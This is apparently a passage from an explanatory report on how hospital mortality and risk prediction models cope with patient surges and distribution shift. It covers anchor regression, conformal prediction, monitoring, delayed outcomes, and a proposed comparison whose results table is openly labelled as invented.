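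Londschien and colleagues found a partial exception. Their method, anchor regression, adds a penalty to the usual squared error when a model's predictions are too high on average in one dataset and too low in another:

loss = sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over datasets of (number of records × average error²)

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary training, and larger values penalise such differences more heavily. The researchers used nine intensive-care databases with 400,000 patients. When they predicted a blood measure of kidney function, the penalty reduced the error by about 1 percent for several databases and 3 percent for a Chinese children's hospital. For some databases, this improvement matched the gain from doubling the number of local patients. But choosing γ was difficult, because tests on familiar hospitals favoured values that were too small for the most unusual hospitals.

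The same study shows that outside data become less useful as a hospital gathers more local patients. With very few, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to its own patients, and with enough, it should train a new model from scratch. For the children's hospital, training on fewer than 100 local patients was enough to match the model trained on six mainly adult databases. If surge patients differ from ordinary ones as much as children differ from adults, a large outside dataset may save a hospital only a few weeks of data collection.

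Pooling patients also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay reliable when patient testing changes. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may work for new patients but not with new measurement practices, and both may change in an overloaded hospital.

### Adding system load as an input

A model that uses bed or staffing figures as inputs can account for crowding from the first day of a surge, but it can go wrong when the load exceeds the highest level in its training data. Londschien and colleagues point out that tree-based models predict constant values outside the range of their training data, whereas linear models extend the trend they learned.

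Suppose a patient's risk of dying was 10 percent when 75 percent of beds were full and 12 percent when 95 percent were full, the highest occupancy on record. At 150 percent occupancy, a tree-based model still predicts 12 percent. A linear model predicts 17.5 percent, which is right only if the risk keeps rising at the same rate. If care breaks down once the beds run out, both predictions are too low.

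Crowding also tends to coincide with particular diseases. If a hospital's fullest weeks have always fallen in influenza season, a model may treat deaths caused by influenza as an effect of crowding. Separating the two effects is one of the better uses of a simulator.

### Abstaining, and knowing when to stop

Instead of correcting a model, a hospital can try to identify the patients for whom it is unreliable. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, and aims for the set to contain the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, such as 90 percent. For a model that predicts death in hospital, it works as follows:

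1. Developers take patients with known outcomes who were not used in training.
2. For each patient, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.
3. They find the limit that 90 percent of these scores stay within.
4. A new patient's set includes every outcome whose score would be within the limit.

If the limit is 0.6, a patient with a 20 percent risk of death gets a set containing only "survives". A patient with a 50 percent risk gets both "survives" and "dies", a sign that a doctor should decide without the model.

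*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals. The study used separate hospitals for training, setting the limits and testing. Its version of the method set different limits for patients with and without a certain measurement, because hospitals differ in what they record. With one type of model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5 percent of all patients but only 16.1 percent of those who died.

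Fewer than 11 percent of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have come close to the 90 percent target. Setting the limits by outcome and predicted risk raised the figure for patients who died to 90.8 percent. However, 63.7 percent of all patients then got a set containing both survival and death, which gives a doctor no information.

The 90 percent guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the ones used to choose the limit. If every set contains only "survives" and the death rate rises from 10 to 20 percent, coverage drops from 90 to 80 percent. The drop was much larger in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), where coverage fell from near its target to between 21 and 25 percent when the researchers applied kidney disease models to a very different group of patients. They used a demonstration dataset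 and present the result only as an illustration.

A simpler approach is to discard a model's least confident predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on satellite images. As the researchers degraded the images, discarding the least confident 10 percent of predictions stopped improving accuracy, because the models had become confident in their errors. The same could happen with a sepsis model that has learned to treat fever as a strong sign of bacterial infection.

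Hospitals can also monitor incoming records for changes without waiting for outcomes, but it is hard to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight prediction tasks on business records from the COVID-19 period. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight, but the size of the shift gave almost no indication of how badly the predictions failed. Retraining every three months raised coverage by 18.9 percentage points on one badly affected task and by 2.2 on another. Hospitals therefore have good reason to check outcomes after a shift alarm, but little reason to replace the model based on the alarm alone.

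Pausing the model, as the University of Michigan did, requires no new data and stops false alarms immediately, but it also stops correct alerts. If a hospital accepts up to nine false alarms for each correct alert, it should pause the model when precision falls below 10 percent. Staff could estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of alerts, but 100 alerts would be too few to distinguish 7 percent from 10 percent reliably.

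### Late data or early guesses

Updating a model requires real patients' outcomes, and waiting for them does the most harm when treatment is changing quickly. If better treatment lowers the death rate by two percentage points a week, a hospital that recalibrates on patients admitted five weeks ago will predict a risk about ten points too high. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured the effect of such delays in non-clinical forecasting. Accuracy got worse as the true values took longer to arrive, even though the forecaster could still use new inputs at once.

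Developers can train a model on synthetic surge data without waiting for real cases, but the data depend on their guess about the disease, which may be very wrong. Recalibrating the model on last month's patients at least uses data from people with the actual disease.

A hospital could combine the two approaches by training several versions of a model before a surge, each on a different kind of synthetic outbreak, and choosing between them when the first reports arrive. Clalit's experience suggests that reports from abroad may come early enough. But the hospital would still have to show that the chosen version works better than adjusting a model of a related disease to the same reports.

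### A fair comparison

The most informative experiment would compare four versions of one model on the same real surge patients: ordinary training and stress training, each with and without recalibration. Developers would finalise the synthetic data before looking at the surge data, and each week's recalibration would use only the outcomes known by then. The table shows invented results for a surge in which the first outcomes are known after five weeks and treatment later improves.

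| Version | AUROC, whole surge | Predicted deaths per 100 actual, weeks 1–5 | Predicted deaths per 100 actual, weeks 6–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.75 | 50 | 70 |
| Ordinary training, recalibrated | 0.75 | 50 | 105 |
| Stress training | 0.78 | 80 | 125 |
| Stress training, recalibrated | 0.78 | 80 | 105 |

In this example, stress training gives better risk estimates for the first five weeks, when recalibration is impossible. After that, the stress-trained model predicts too many deaths unless the hospital recalibrates it. It also ranks patients better, which remains useful throughout because recalibration barely changes their order. If the AUROC were 0.75 in every row, stress training would help only in those first five weeks, and published death rates from a related disease might provide the same benefit.

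Northwell's first wave would be large enough for such a test, with about 2,100 deaths among its 9,235 patients. The team would need a model trained on pneumonia patients treated at the same hospitals before 2020. To measure the effect of crowding as well, it would also need staffing and bed records.
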